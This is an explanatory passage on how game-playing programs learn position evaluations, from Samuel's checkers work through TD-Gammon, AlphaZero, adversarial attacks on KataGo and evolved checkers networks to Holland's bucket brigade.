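| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
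| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results when the program was playing its best. Whenever Beta lost, it adopted Alpha's weights, so Alpha's opponent got stronger too. The number of wins therefore measures only whether Alpha had improved on recent versions of itself. The evidence of real progress comes from the program's games against a small number of people.

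The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later held it again with the opposite sign. Samuel had already removed one source of instability. At first, the program stored a score, changed its weights and then compared the old score with one calculated from the new weights, which made the weights swing back and forth. Samuel stopped this by having the program recalculate the stored score after each change of weights.

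Bad opponents caused another problem. If an opponent blundered, the program's position improved, delta was positive, and the terms that had been favourable got credit for the opponent's mistake. The program could then learn that a poor position was promising. Samuel therefore made the corrections for positive deltas milder. When the stored score and delta were both positive, the program now adjusted only the terms that had counted against it. In the example above, it would have changed the correlation for the centre but not the one for mobility.

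The program also gave credit to the wrong moves. It ignored any delta below a minimum size to keep out noise. Quiet moves that prepare an attack seldom change the score by much, so the program skipped them and gave the credit they deserved to the position just before a major capture. To fix this, Samuel had the program keep comparing with the same earlier position until delta passed the minimum. This let it credit the preparation, but it could also go back too far and credit a position that had little to do with the capture. To limit that risk, he had the program do a short search before storing a score, which made the score more accurate and allowed a slightly lower minimum.

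Samuel made two more changes before the second series. He introduced new terms every 32 moves instead of every eight, because they had been dominating the evaluation on too little evidence. He also had Beta adopt Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in this series, lost four and drew six.

Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable. Beta changed its weights less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the changes for some games, so Alpha often faced a weaker opponent. The starting terms were also better, because he chose them using the results of the first series. The weights settled down and stayed fairly stable in further games. But he did not think he had played enough games to show that the procedure was completely stable or would find the best weights.

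### A sense of direction

Samuel also tested a simpler method, *rote learning*, in which the weights stay fixed and the program stores positions with the scores its searches gave them. If a search three moves deep ends at a stored position whose score came from another search three moves deep, the program has in effect looked six moves ahead. When it stores that result, a later search can build on it.

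This created a problem when the program had two kings against one. That is a win from almost any position, so after enough games the program would have stored nearly all of these positions as wins. Every move it considered would then lead to a win, including moves that wasted time, and it would have no basis for choosing the one that finished the game. The five-square player who always steps right had the same problem.

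Samuel solved it by slightly shrinking the size of a score for each move it is passed back through the search. If a win is worth 100 and loses one point per move, a win in three moves scores 97 and a win in nine scores 91, so the program chooses the faster win. It also chooses the slower loss, because a loss in nine moves scores −91 and a loss in three scores −97. Samuel called this a "sense of direction" and said that several early attempts at learning failed because they lacked it. The designer had to supply this part of the evaluation, as with the discount in the five-square game.

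With about 53,000 stored positions, the rote learner played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but it still played the middle game poorly. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly. The program that learned weights opened badly but played a good middle game, since its weights applied to positions it had never seen. It could usually win once it was a piece ahead, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a particular corner. The fixed term, piece advantage, was presumably little help there because it stays the same until the final capture.

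### Learning from the moves of masters

Eight years later, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), replaced the learning signal. The program now worked through about 250,000 positions from games between strong players and compared its own ranking of the legal moves with the move in the book. For each term, it counted the alternatives on which the term had a lower value than on the book move (L) and those on which it had a higher value (H). The weight was simply

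C = (L − H)/(L + H).

If a term is lower for six alternatives and higher for two, its weight is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

The program no longer had to check its scores against its own later scores, and it could study 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one. But it was now learning to agree with experts without any information about why they chose a move, and it treated every other move as inferior even when several were equally good.

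The change of signal altered which terms the program weighted heavily. During the 1959 self-play, it had discarded a term for control of the back row, which keeps the opponent from getting kings, and kept only a narrower version with a small weight. In 1967, Samuel's program divided the game into six phases, and a similar term had one of the two largest weights in four of them. The two programs differed in other ways, so the signal may not be the whole explanation. Still, the benefit of guarding the back row often comes many moves later, and masters' moves reflect it long before a capture affects delta.

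Samuel also replaced the plain sum with *signature tables*, an idea from Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT. A sum gives a feature the same weight whatever else is on the board, while a signature table has a separate entry for each combination of features, so a strong back row can be worth a lot in one combination and nothing in another. A table for three features, each recorded as −1, 0 or 1, has 27 entries. The final version fed the results of small tables into larger ones.

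After about 175,000 book moves, the tables scored 0.48 on the same L-and-H measure, now applied to the whole evaluation, while the sum had levelled off at 0.26. This means the tables rated the book move above about 74% of the alternatives, and the sum rated it above about 63%. These tests used almost no look-ahead, so the figures measure the evaluation itself. In a separate test on 895 positions, the tables ranked the book move first, with no ties, 38% of the time, and in another 26% of positions only one other move scored as high or higher.

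More terms did not always help. Samuel found that many weak terms could combine by chance to outweigh a good one, and when he replayed six of the program's worst moves with 10 terms instead of 15, two clearly improved. Sacrifices also remained difficult. A player may give up a man for a better position and win it back several moves later, but a short preliminary search reaches only the loss, so the program may discard the move. In principle, the right balance between pieces and position would solve this, but Samuel found that only a deeper search could judge such positions, because too much depended on their details. He made no progress on getting the program to invent its own terms.

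The tables did not live up to their early promise. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into positions it handled very badly. He described its learning as "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of a good method, because each correction assigned credit or blame to all the terms more or less indiscriminately. He thought he should also have given the program the experts' reasons for their moves.

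### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962, Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Connecticut. The win is famous as a victory over a master, and IBM's newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team built the far stronger checkers program Chinook. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and did not play in the leading tournaments.

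The game was poor by expert standards. According to Chinook's analysis, it was even until Nealey moved the last man off the back row, which gave Samuel's program a king for nothing. The program later weakened its own back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw, which Nealey missed. Nealey nevertheless wrote that the machine had played the ending "without one misstep". In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

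Samuel did not claim that the program could beat masters. He reported that Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four postal games against the program in 1965 and drew one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer instead describes the program losing eight games in 1966, four to Hellman and four to the challenger Derek Oldbury. The two accounts may refer to different matches, but neither includes a win for the program.

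IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master, which is fairer. The program in the 1959 paper stored scores from searches, but IBM's article says it recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss.

The story of the 1962 game had a lasting effect on research. By the 1970s, magazines were reporting that computers could not lose at checkers. According to the University of Alberta, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's science funding council in 1992 why it had refused to fund work on the game, and the member began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's group solved checkers in 2007 by proving that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw.

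## TD-Gammon and AlphaZero: values learned from the final result

Samuel had to give pieces a fixed value because his program seldom searched far enough to reach the end of a game. A program that plays its training games to the end can learn from a better signal, the result under the rules, so nobody needs to tell it that pieces matter. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, came close to the best human players with the result as its only learning signal. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go in 2017. The two programs used different methods to spread a single result over all the positions that led to it.

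### Learning from the next estimate

Sutton (1988) introduced temporal-difference learning as a general way to learn predictions. It needs no teacher, because each new observation serves as the training example for the prediction before it. After a step from state s to state s′, the learner makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the learner received plus the value it now expects, minus the value it expected before. The step size α sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. Samuel's delta was the same kind of difference, but it did not use the result of a finished game. Neuroscientists later found a signal resembling the prediction error in the dopamine cells of animals.

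In the five-square game, let α be 0.1, γ be 1 and the initial value of every square be 0.5. The rewards are the same as before, and the value after the game ends is 0. Suppose the coin-tossing player visits squares three, two and one and then falls off the left end. The first two steps produce no error, because all three squares are valued at 0.5. On the last step the player expected 0.5 and got 0, so the value of square one changes to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. The other squares keep their values, even though the player passed through squares three and two before losing.

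If the player takes the same unlucky route again, square two's value drops to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.5) = 0.495, because the next square is now worth 0.45. On a third such walk, square three's value drops too.

| After | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 0.4500 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Two losses | 0.4050 | 0.4950 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
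| Three losses | 0.3645 | 0.4860 | 0.4995 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Three losses, waiting for each result | 0.3645 | 0.3645 | 0.3645 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| True value | 0.1667 | 0.3333 | 0.5000 | 0.6667 | 0.8333 |

The fourth row shows a simpler method, usually called *Monte Carlo* learning, which waits for the game to end and then moves the value of every visited square a tenth of the way towards the result. A loss affects all three squares at once, but it counts equally against each of them. After three losses, the Monte Carlo estimate for square three is much too low, while the temporal-difference estimate is still close to the correct value. For square two, the Monte Carlo estimate is more accurate. Over longer training on this game, temporal-difference learning gave more accurate values, averaged over 100 runs.

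The advantage of temporal-difference learning is easiest to see with an unfamiliar position. Suppose a player reaches a new position in only one game, and it leads straight to a familiar position that has won 75 games out of 100, but the player loses. A method that waits for the final result has only that one loss to judge the new position by. Temporal-difference learning moves the new position's value towards 0.75, a far better guess because it draws on the other hundred games. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* makes a related point with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive, sits in a jam for 25 minutes and now expects another 25. The commuter can revise the first estimate towards 50 minutes before getting home.

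Errors spread too. If the familiar position's 0.75 is wrong, the error carries over to the new position's estimate, and only later results can correct both.

### A backgammon player trained on its own games

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A checker standing alone can be hit, which sends it back to the start, and several checkers together can block the opponent. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. If the opponent has not taken any off, the win is called a *gammon* and counts double.

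Deep search is impractical in backgammon because each turn has 21 possible dice combinations, with about 20 legal moves for each. A program therefore depends heavily on its evaluation of positions. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that takes the number of checkers each side has at each location and passes them through a layer of hidden units. It then estimates the chances of four outcomes, an ordinary win or a gammon for either side. The same network plays both sides. For each roll, it scores the position after every legal move and chooses the move with the best expected result for the player whose turn it is.

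A table can hold a separate value for each of five squares, but backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, so the learner has to adjust the network's weights instead. Tesauro used the rule

w(t+1) − w(t) = α[Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Y(t) is the network's prediction for the position at time t, and ∇Y(k) measures how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction for an earlier position k. The bracket is again the prediction error, with no reward during the game. λ determines how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ were 0.5, the position one step back would receive half of the correction, the one before it a quarter, and so on. At λ = 0, only the latest prediction is corrected. Information about winning enters only at the end of the game, when the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

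The network's weights were random at first, so it played randomly. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving lone checkers exposed and build blocking points. More complicated ideas took tens of thousands of games. The best network that received only the raw board had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 training games. It was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and used features that Tesauro had designed by hand.

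Tesauro then gave the new network Neurogammon's features as extra inputs. This version, the one that became famous, was far stronger than either predecessor. It still learned only from the final result, but people had supplied some of the concepts it could use to express what it learned. They had also supplied its policy for doubling the stakes. Tesauro applied a formula from the 1970s to the trained network's estimates.

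| Version | Opponents | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several leading players | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1998 match | The world champion | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |

Version 2.1 had played 1.5 million games against itself, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. The matches against humans are small samples for a game with dice. A single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, so a one-point loss over 40 games cannot show who was better. Expert analysis of individual moves is more informative. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, studied dozens of the program's games and judged its positional understanding far better than Woolsey's own, but found weaknesses in technical positions that a person could calculate.

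TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For thirty years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening rolls by moving a checker to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher. Researchers had the program play out the position after each move thousands of times with different dice, and its choice did better. The test was partly circular because the program played both sides, but tournament players tried the move, did well with it, and abandoned the old one. A network trained to copy experts would presumably have learned their mistake.

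TD-Gammon's evaluations were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing between good moves can require finer distinctions. Tesauro explains that the network can still rank moves correctly because the candidate positions all come from small changes to the same board, so it makes nearly the same error on each. If two moves are worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network scores them 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the better one.

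### Why dice made learning easier

Some researchers doubted that temporal-difference learning was the main reason for this success, and Tesauro himself attributed much of it to backgammon. The dice led the network into positions it would not have chosen, so it explored widely without any extra mechanism. The dice and the rule that checkers only move forwards also ensured that even random players eventually finished their games. In a game without chance, two untrained players might repeat the same moves forever and never produce a result to learn from.

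The function the network had to learn was also smoother than in chess, because moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only a little, while moving one pawn can turn a won position into a drawn or lost one. Basic competence was also easy to learn, since a simple sum that penalised exposed checkers and rewarded blocking points was enough to beat a typical human novice. The network found roughly such a sum first and learned the exceptions later. For instance, it learned that a point worth holding early in the game becomes a liability once the other checkers have reached the home board.

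Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program that trains only against itself might stay within a narrow set of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" whose evaluations are consistent with its own play. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go. He suggested adding randomness, for example by varying the starting positions or sometimes choosing moves by chance.

### AlphaZero's two outputs

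AlphaZero descends from AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AlphaGo first learned from human games and used some hand-made Go features. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither, and AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to three games.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs. One is a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player to move. The other, p, gives a probability to each possible move. The program plays against itself, and at the end of each game the rules supply the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the quantity

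(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p agree with π, the probabilities that a search produced for the same position. The last term discourages large weights θ.

If the program wins 60 of 100 training games from a certain type of position, draws 20 and loses 20, the single number with the smallest average squared error is the average result, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. So v becomes a forecast of how AlphaZero will do against itself, which may differ from how a person would do from the same position.

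AlphaZero trains v on the final result, so it waits for the game to end instead of using temporal-difference learning. If a player has a winning position on move 30 but blunders on move 60 and loses, the program labels the move 30 position as a loss. Over millions of games, such misleading labels largely average out. Waiting also removes one way for errors to spread, because v never learns directly from another estimate.

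Search makes this method work much better. Before each training move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each line favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to high values so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the average for every move along the line. The moves that the search tries most often are generally better than the network's first choices. The network learns to imitate these more frequently searched moves, so the next search starts from better guesses. The value output also improves because it learns from the results of better games.

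Averaging suits an evaluator that makes occasional large errors. If a player can choose among positions that the network scores at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the 0.9 is a mistake, minimax still returns 0.9. Averaging returns 0.4, which further search beneath the overrated position can lower. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the method works well with a neural network, although Stockfish now combines a network with minimax search very successfully.

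DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match at three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

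These results are dated, because the version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero still used a hand-written evaluation. But the matches showed that an evaluation learned from the results of games could beat the best one people had written.

The same training procedure works for different games, but the values it learns are specific to each game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the chess network cannot play Go well.

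### When material began to matter

Nobody told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a pawn. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined saved copies of the network from different stages of a training run of one million steps to find out when such ideas appeared. They took 100,000 positions and calculated familiar quantities for each, such as the difference in material and Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and mobility. For each saved network, they then looked for the weights w and constant b that made

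tanh(w · c + b)

as close as possible to AlphaZero's value, where c is the list of quantities and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight means that the quantity helps to predict the value at that stage.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, assessed the same development by looking at samples of 100 games between successive versions. He had not yet seen any of the measurements.

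| Training steps | What predicted AlphaZero's value | Kramnik's view of the play |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to count | Crude sense of material; loses pieces in complicated exchanges |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count | Solid on material; misjudges attacks on the king |
| 64,000 | These continue to develop | Better judgement of king safety |
| 128,000 | Piece values close to the conventional ones | Much better at telling which attacks will succeed |

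AlphaZero had rediscovered a good part of Shannon's formula, in roughly the order in which people learn it. The traditional piece values are therefore a fair summary of what wins games, even for a program that was not given them. But AlphaZero also gave up material early, for an advantage that helped it much later, more often than traditional engines did. The two findings are compatible because the fitted weights describe an average over many positions, and a sacrifice is an exception.

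McGrath and colleagues also tested whether simple formulas could extract chess concepts from the network's internal activity. By 64,000 training steps, one could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero's network evidently looks ahead somewhat by itself, whereas Shannon left such threats to the search.

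In each of the 12 positions where the formula most overestimated White's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish 8 applied its evaluation only to quiet positions, but AlphaZero's search could stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network had to evaluate positions in the middle of one.

All this evidence is correlational. A formula that reads king safety from the network may be detecting something that merely accompanies it, and the formula cannot show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. The method also finds only concepts that a researcher thought to test. Networks trained on the same signal can also develop different styles. In four training runs that differed only in their random starting points, two networks strongly preferred one reply to a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, and the other two preferred another. Both replies are sound, so game results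 did little to favor one over the other.

### What people still supplied

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge except the rules, but the rules do a lot of work. Silver and colleagues list what the program received:

- an input and output format that matches the grid of the board and includes facts such as castling rights and repeated positions;
- the rules themselves, which the search uses to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it;
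- the typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the amount of random noise added to encourage exploration;
- a maximum game length, after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw.

That noise partly serves the same purpose as the dice in backgammon. People also designed the search procedure and the learning rule, although researchers have since used machines to discover learning rules too.

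The choice of how to score results affects every value the program learns. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a certain draw is worth as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. If a draw counted as −0.5 instead, the program would learn to prefer the gamble. TD-Gammon likewise learned to give more weight to gammons than to ordinary wins and losses because gammons count double.

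Even the final result sometimes came partly from the network. In 80% of games in the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program resigned if the network gave it an expected score of 5% or less. If the network wrongly rated a position as hopeless, the game would then be recorded as a loss, which would seem to confirm the error. The other 20% of games continued to the end, so the network could still learn that such a position was worth playing.

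MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without using the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how the program learns to predict what follows each move and uses those predictions to plan. It interacts with the real game only when it makes a move. MuZero matched the superhuman level of earlier programs in board games and outperformed earlier learning methods on Atari video games, which have no simple set of rules for a programmer to supply.

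A learned model introduces its own errors. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than during training. On Atari, its play improved up to about 100 simulations per search and then levelled off or got slightly worse, presumably because its model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. The standard for what counted as good still came from the game's wins or points rather than from MuZero, and people supplied the search and the learning rule.

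### Positions that training play never reached

Suppose all the values in the five-square game start at 0.5 again, but the player who always steps right replaces the coin. Every game then goes from square three to four, to five, and to victory. The values of those three squares climb towards 1, while squares one and two stay at 0.5. Nothing in training shows that these two values are meaningless, because the player never uses them. If an opponent could push the player back to square one, the player would be relying on a value that no game had tested.

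A neural network has an advantage because it can apply what it learned in one board position to similar ones. How far this generalizes is hard to predict, and in Go it generalized less than almost anyone expected.

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it, so judging which groups are safe is a basic skill. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns this as AlphaZero does, by playing against itself, and its value output predicts who will win those games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network during its own search. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

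At first, the attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points in 99.9% of games. After Wang and colleagues blocked early passing, the attacker got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group.

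KataGo lost 95.7% of these games while examining 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72%. More search helps, but the same network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it.

The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. Human experts learned its method and used it without a computer to beat several top programs. Self-play had not removed this weakness, probably because nothing in training led either side to build these rings and attack them. Researchers had some reason to hope that such weaknesses would disappear by themselves, because in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

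The obvious remedy is to include the missing positions in training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| Repair | New attacker's wins | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on hand-picked ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
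| A vision transformer, a different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings. The original attacker stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues continued the attacker's training against the repaired versions, and it learned to win with larger, longer rings. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, getting the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

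The nine rounds of attack and defence were more thorough. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version almost always beat the attackers it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the defensive training had helped. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% even at the much deeper setting in the table. All of these attacks used rings, and the differences between them were subtle to people, who could defend against one as easily as another, but the network had not learned a rule that covered them all.

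KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its judgement from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local test for safe groups that failed on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to a professional level. It made the same mistake with rings. Self-play is therefore the most likely cause, since a program that plays only itself can settle on a faulty way of judging groups if neither side ever exploits the fault. A much deeper transformer might still behave differently.

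A learned value is therefore reliable only for the kinds of positions reached in training play, and that range can be surprisingly narrow. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every common human opening, so its values were reliable across positions that arise in ordinary strong play. KataGo's values failed in positions that no strong player would normally create, even after it had trained on similar ones.

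In the January 2025 revision of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still report no repair that survives a newly trained attacker. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, because defending against any one attack takes little computing power. Finding the attacks takes much more, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Another possibility is to train the program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well the networks of 2026 would defend their rings.

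## Heuristics found by evolution and by language models

TD-Gammon and AlphaZero used the result of a game to correct the values of the positions that led to it. An evolutionary algorithm uses results only to measure fitness, so it keeps or discards each evaluation function as a whole. This method works on anything a computer can run and score, including a list of weights, a neural network or a piece of code.

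### Fifteen networks and their offspring

In 2001, Chellapilla and Fogel, in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, described a checkers program produced in this way. It is better known as Blondie24, the name used in Skycak (2022), in *Reimplementing Blondie24*. Its evaluation function is a neural network with 5,046 adjustable numbers, which takes the contents of the 32 playing squares and returns a score between −1 and 1. A minimax search uses these scores to choose moves. Evolution started from 15 random networks, and each generation had four steps:

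1. Each of the 15 parents produces one offspring, a copy with a small random change to every weight. The value of a king, initially two men, can also change slightly.
2. Each of the 30 networks plays five games as red against opponents drawn at random from the same population. That makes 150 games, so a network plays ten on average.
3. Each network receives 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss.
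4. The 15 networks with the most points become the next parents.

Chellapilla and Fogel ran this for 840 generations, or 126,000 games, which took six months on a 400-megahertz computer. They chose the point values because these seemed reasonable, but the values affect what evolves. A network that wins six games and loses four scores −2, while one that draws all ten scores 0, so selection favours the more cautious network.

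The selection step carries little information. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 networks out of 30, so each choice conveys at most 27 bits, the equivalent of 27 yes-or-no answers. Over the whole run, that comes to fewer than five bits per weight. TD-Gammon, by comparison, got an error after every move that indicated which way to change each weight. A mutation changes all the weights at random, and the offspring may survive only because it faced weak opponents.

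Evolution, however, never trains one estimate on another, so a wrong value for one position can't spread to others. Its weak signal can also be enough in a suitable game. In backgammon, researchers produced a competitive network with about 4,000 weights using simple hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help in play against the current version.

The best checkers network played 165 games against people on a gaming website, with the researchers entering its moves. Its rating averaged 2046, which put it in the expert class, one below master, and above 99.61% of the site's rated players. An earlier network, described in *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999), had reached a rating of 1750.

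### How much did the network know already?

Chellapilla and Fogel compare their program to a person who plays checkers without being told the object of the game and receives only a point total after at least five games. The program had slightly more information than this comparison implies. Its search scored every won position as exactly 1 and every lost one as −1, so it could detect a win once one was close enough. The network's first layer also covered every square block of the board from three by three upwards, which gave it information about which squares were neighbours.

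The program also received the difference in pieces, which went directly to the network's output. Samuel had fixed this feature's weight because his program could not learn it reliably. In principle, evolution could discover whether extra pieces were good or bad, but Chellapilla and Fogel report that the best networks in the first generation already relied on the piece difference.

To measure what the rest of the network added, they matched it against a program that only counted pieces. When both searched equally far ahead, the network won ten games, lost one and drew three, with a strong checkers program playing out the unfinished games. Counting pieces is faster, so in a second match both had two minutes to search. The counting program typically looked one extra move ahead for each side, but the network still won eight games, lost two and drew four. The first result is unlikely to be luck,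 but the second could be, since two equal players would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Even so, the network had clearly learned something about position as well as material.

Evolution has also improved chess evaluation functions. In *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues combined values for pieces and their positions with neural networks that assessed particular sections of the board. By playing against itself, the program gained almost 400 rating points, giving it an expected score of about 90% against its starting version. In tests against the program Pocket Fritz 2.0, it performed above master level.

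In these programs, evolution set the numbers in a structure that people had chosen. *Genetic programming* evolves the structure too, by altering small programs and exchanging parts between them. In *GP-EndChess*, Hauptman and Sipper used it to evolve chess endgame players. These won or drew against a strategy based on human expertise and drew against Crafty, which had come second in the 2004 Computer Chess Championship. Genetic programming can to some extent invent its own terms, as Samuel had wanted his program to do, although people still choose the building blocks.

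### Rules that pay the rules before them

A network that plays well may contain useless or harmful parts, and its point total does not reveal them. John Holland's *classifier systems* address this by scoring each part separately. They consist of many simple rules, each with a condition and an action, which trigger one another by posting messages. Each rule's score, called its *strength*, estimates how useful the rule is.

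When several rules match the current messages, they compete by bidding a fraction of their strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. In Holland's (1985) *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, a winning rule gives the strength it bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and the environment rewards the rules that are active when the system achieves something. Holland compares each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if customers pay at least as much as the supplies cost.

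Suppose rule A opens a door, rule B walks through it, and rule C picks up food worth 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of that. The environment triggers A, so no other rule receives A's bid.

| After | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Second run | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| Third run | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
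| Many runs | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first run, C pays 10 to B and receives 50, so its strength rises to 140. A and B break even because they receive as much as they pay. On the second run, C's bid is 14, so B makes a profit of 4. B then bids more on the third run, so A makes a profit too. The strengths settle at 500, where every rule bids 50, which equals the value of the food.

This is temporal-difference learning in another form. With these bids, each run moves A's strength a tenth of the way towards B's, just as the earlier update moved the value of one square towards the value of the next. Bull notes in *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* that the credit rule in ZCS, a later classifier system, closely resembles Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that learns the values of actions.

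The bucket brigade is also slow over long chains, since a payoff needs about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps back. Holland's remedy is a general rule that stays active throughout a plan such as going home. This rule receives a share of the payoff when the agent arrives, and the next time the plan begins, it passes some of that share directly to the rule that started it.

A rule could also post a message that normally earns payment without doing the work behind it. Holland calls such a rule a parasite. Suppose rule P posts the same message as B but never walks through the door. C needs both the message and food within reach, so it does not act, and P receives nothing. P still pays for its own turn, so its strength falls from 100 to 90, 81 and 73 until it stops winning the bidding. P fails because it is paid only if the next rule can act, which depends on the state of the environment.

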